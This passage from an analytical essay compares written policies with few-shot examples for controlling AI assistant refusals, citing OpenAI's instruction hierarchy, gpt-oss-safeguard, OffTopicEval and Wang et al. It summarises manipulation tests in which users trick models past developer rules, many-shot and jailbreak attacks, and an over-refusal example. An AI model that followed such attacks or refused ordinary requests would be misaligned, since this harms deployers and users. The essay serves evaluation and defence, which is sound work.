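The main argument for this view is that a sample refusal can fit several rules, while a written instruction such as "Answer only questions about cooking" removes that ambiguity by stating which feature of a request matters. The company's lawyers can also read that instruction and object to it before the assistant goes live, but they can't inspect a rule the model has inferred from six sample exchanges.

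OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that specific written policies reduce variation across similar prompts and give people outside the company something to debate, whereas a rule only to be helpful and safe would leave the model to decide what to refuse.

### Giving instructions a rank

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, each instruction has a level of authority, listed here from highest to lowest:

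1. Root: fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, that no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users.
3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds an application, including its system prompt.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults, such as not swearing, that context alone can override.
6. No authority: the assistant's own messages, output from tools, and quoted text.

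Developers can put examples in a prompt by inserting assistant messages that the model never wrote. Those messages have no authority, and OpenAI doesn't want even a model's own earlier messages to affect how it interprets higher-ranking rules. A model that followed this perfectly would be immune to many-shot attacks. It would also have no obligation to follow a deployer's sample refusals unless the deployer instructed it in writing to treat them as a guide.

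A rule's rank doesn't depend on where it appears in the prompt. But when two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one takes precedence, so a model that follows its latest instruction is sometimes doing what OpenAI intends.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes tests of how well models follow developers' rules when users try to get around them. In one test, the developer banned a phrase and the user tried to trick the model into producing it. The open model gpt-oss-120b obeyed the developer 90.9% of the time, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 66.1%. When the developer asked them to protect a password, they succeeded 100% and 94.6% of the time, respectively. One model can follow even a simple, unambiguous rule much less reliably than another,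 and the same model can follow one rule more reliably than a similar rule.

### Models that read the policy

OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to learn written safety policies directly and reason about what is safe, a method it calls deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) extends this approach to classifiers, which label content.

Developers train a traditional safety classifier on thousands of samples labeled according to a policy. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it infers the line from what the unsafe samples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy and the content together, and the model reasons about them before giving a decision. The developer can read the reasoning, edit the policy and try again.

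OpenAI tested this with several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built from. The scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that applied each one correctly 92.6% of the time would score 46.3%.

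The gain of almost 14 points over gpt-oss-120b came from further training. OpenAI trained the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. The model therefore needed many judged cases to learn to apply written rules well. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though a deployer is unlikely to put that many examples in a system prompt.

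Reading a policy also takes more computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. The company often uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check.

### Where rules run out

The main objection to relying on rules is that they are vague where a deployer most needs guidance. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. For example, a ban on "dangerous challenges" leaves open whether a teenager may ask about training for a marathon.

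OpenAI compares its rules to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it. OpenAI also doesn't expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Jin and colleagues made much the same argument, using the example of an instructor whose students attack a practice website.

Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI points out that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. Such a model may then behave differently in a new situation, just as it may infer the wrong rule from a few examples in a prompt.

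OpenAI therefore adds a few examples to its rules, often of hard requests near an important boundary. Each example usually pairs a reply that follows the policy with one that breaks it. When a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company, the good reply gives the plan, and the bad one begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. The bad reply shows the mistake to avoid, which the good reply alone would not.

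Clear labelling of the bad reply is probably important. In Liu and colleagues' tests, bad advice had almost no effect on Gemini when the prompt marked it as a negative example. But OpenAI wrote the *Model Spec* mainly for people, so its use of paired examples isn't evidence that they work in a system prompt.

Some practical advice for deployers also combines rules with examples. LM Studio, a company whose software runs models on a user's own computer, offers a policy template in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The template begins with definitions, then lists what does and doesn't break the policy, and ends with four labelled examples.

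Two of those examples break the policy and two don't, a sensible precaution against majority-label bias. But both permitted examples come last, so recency bias would make the model more lenient. LM Studio gives no results with the examples removed or reordered.

### Adding examples to a detailed policy

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested system prompts much like those a company might write. They created 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as answering basic banking questions or finding hotels. In English, each assistant received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it. The researchers also had a model rewrite the outside questions to look like part of the job.

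The out-of-scope questions were harmless, so the experiment tests a company's limits on scope rather than on dangerous content. It does measure both kinds of error.

With the full prompts, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 99.6% of questions within its job but refused only 69.7% of undisguised questions outside it and 4.2% of disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.8% of questions within its job and refused about 95% of both kinds of question outside it. A detailed policy can evidently draw a fairly accurate line, but only if the model applies it well.

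Lei and colleagues also built up the prompts one part at a time. They don't name the parts in their results, but the prompt headings show the order. The first four parts describe the assistant's job and what it may and may not do. The rest are, in order, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard refusal, the examples and a summary. The table shows the share of disguised outside questions that each model refused as the prompt grew.

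| Model | First four parts | With resistance rules | With standard refusal | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.5% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.4% | 21.1% | 24.8% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 31.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% | 75.1% |
| Phi-4 | 7.6% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 6.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 25.3% |

The resistance rules produced the largest gain in every model except Llama. Adding the examples then made four of the five models refuse fewer disguised questions.

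For Phi-4, this was mostly a threshold shift. It also accepted more questions within its job (90.9%, up from 88.3%), and d′ barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.84. Mistral accepted more questions outside its job and fewer within it (71.8%, down from 78.0%), and its d′ fell from 1.76 to 1.25.

The choice of examples may explain part of this. The banking assistant's prompt contains three helpful answers and one refusal, so majority-label bias would make the model refuse less. The extra length could also have contributed, because adding the summary lowered refusals of disguised questions again in three of the models. The experiment can't separate these causes or show what the examples would have done without the rules before them.

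Written policies can also weaken during a conversation. Lei and colleagues gave five models a disguised question that they were likely to answer, and then asked further outside questions. With the prompt for a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3-70B refused 99.6% of plain outside questions in a new conversation, but only 53.0% after answering one disguised question. Gemma's refusal rate didn't fall on plain questions, but it fell from 74.2% to 23.3% on disguised ones. The assistant's own mistake seems to act as an example for its later answers, whether or not the developer wants it to.

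Some models improved greatly when a written instruction after the user's message told them to refer back to the system prompt and decide whether to answer before answering. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of questions within its job. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of question, rose from 0.9 to 3.2.

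Gemma refused more disguised questions too, but the share of questions within its job that it accepted fell from 73.7% to 37.1%. Having to make an explicit decision may have helped as much as the reminder did. Either way, a rule in the system prompt seems to have less force by the end of the prompt, which is also a problem for refusal examples.

### Three examples added to a short safety prompt

Wang and colleagues tested much shorter policies. One gave the model the role of a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and the other gave it the task of replying safely. Both also included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the two policies differ less than the names "role" and "task" suggest.

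Each prompt included three added examples, either harmless questions with answers, such as one about the capital of France, or harmful requests with refusals, such as one about hacking into an account. Six attacks applied to AdvBench requests produced 3,120 test prompts per condition, and a judge model decided whether each reply was safe.

The table gives the share of safe replies with each written prompt, and the change in percentage points after adding examples. "Qwen3-8B, reasoning" is the same model set to reason before answering.

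| Model | Role prompt | + answers | + refusals | Task prompt | + answers | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |
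| Average | | +0.1 | −0.9 | | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts by up to 4.5 points and weaken task prompts by up to 21.2 points. They recommend adding refusal examples to role prompts and leaving examples out of task prompts.

The averages give much less support to the first half of that advice. With the role prompt, examples hardly changed the average results across all five models. The paper reports average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for that prompt because it leaves out the reasoning model, although it includes that model in the task prompt averages. By my reading of the table, the 2.0-point gain should be 1.4 points even without the reasoning model.

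The contrast between the prompts remains without the reasoning model in either comparison. The average changes are then +1.4 and +2.2 points with the role prompt, and −7.0 and −6.9 with the task prompt. But the −7.0 depends heavily on Qwen-7B. Among the other three models, harmless answers lowered safety by an average of only 2.3 points.

The gains with the role prompt also mostly disappear on other requests. Across the four datasets and five models, every combination of prompt and examples lowered safety on average, though always by less than one standard deviation. With harmless answers and the role prompt, the average loss was 0.6 points, but excluding the reasoning model changes this to a gain of 0.8 points. About three quarters of that gain comes from Pangu.

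The reasoning model got worse in all four AdvBench combinations, by 4.9 to 15.9 points. This is a warning for the many deployers who now use reasoning models, but it comes from a single small model.

With 3,120 prompts per condition, the largest changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The bigger weakness is that Wang and colleagues used only one wording of each prompt and one set of each kind of example. A different task prompt, or a different choice of three questions, might have reversed some of the results.

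They attribute the losses with the task prompt to diluted attention, which they expect to be worse with refusals because refusals are longer. But the one refusal example they print has 22 words, while the harmless one has 25. Length alone also can't explain the results on Llama-2, where only the harmless answers caused losses.

The written prompts had a much clearer effect than the examples. Compared with no prompt, the role prompt raised the share of safe replies by 9 to 39 percentage points, and the task prompt by 6 to 25. This is good evidence for putting a written instruction first, at least for resisting these attacks. It doesn't show that the instruction made the model better at telling safe from unsafe content, and in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments more explicit rules mainly shifted the threshold.

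### A test a deployer can run

These results can't tell a deployer what a particular set of examples will do to its own prompt and model. The deployer can find out by comparing the written policy alone with the same policy plus examples:

1. Write five sets of examples that illustrate the same policy, each with equal numbers of refusals and answers.
2. Arrange each set in three orders: refusals last, answers last, and alternating.
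3. Collect 500 requests that the assistant should refuse and 500 similar ones that it should answer. Keep near-copies of the examples out of both groups.
4. Run every arrangement in a new conversation and again after a long, ordinary one. In a smaller run, let the assistant first answer something that it should have refused.
5. Have a judge model label the refusals, and check a sample by hand.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model changes, including updates that keep the same name.

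The 15 arrangements and the policy alone make 16 conditions. With 1,000 requests and two conversation lengths, the main test needs 32,000 replies. A small company could begin with fewer sets, but it should keep the requests that the assistant ought to answer.

The deployer also needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. For two conditions with n separate requests each and a refusal rate near p, the 95% margin for the difference is approximately

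margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 requests per condition and a refusal rate of about 95%, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is 1.96 × √(0.095/500), or 0.027. A difference smaller than about 2.7 percentage points is within sampling error. If one set of examples produces 95% correct refusals and another 93%, the deployer has no good reason to prefer the first. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 3,650 requests per condition.

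The margin is wider for rates closer to 50%. If the assistant refuses about 20% of the harmless requests, the margin with 500 requests is 5 percentage points.

Testing the same requests with and without the examples usually makes the comparison more precise, because the deployer can look only at the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose the test uses 500 harmful requests, and adding examples makes the model answer 20 it had refused and refuse 8 it had answered. The net change is 12 requests, or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for this paired comparison is about 1.96 × √28/500, or 2.1 percentage points, so the examples probably made the model less safe.

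When 15 arrangements are tested, one could easily cross the margin by luck, so the deployer should choose an arrangement using one set of requests and confirm the result on new ones. It should check the worst order as well as the average, because if a set of examples helps only when a refusal comes last, a colleague who later adds an answered example to the end of the prompt could undo the benefit without noticing.
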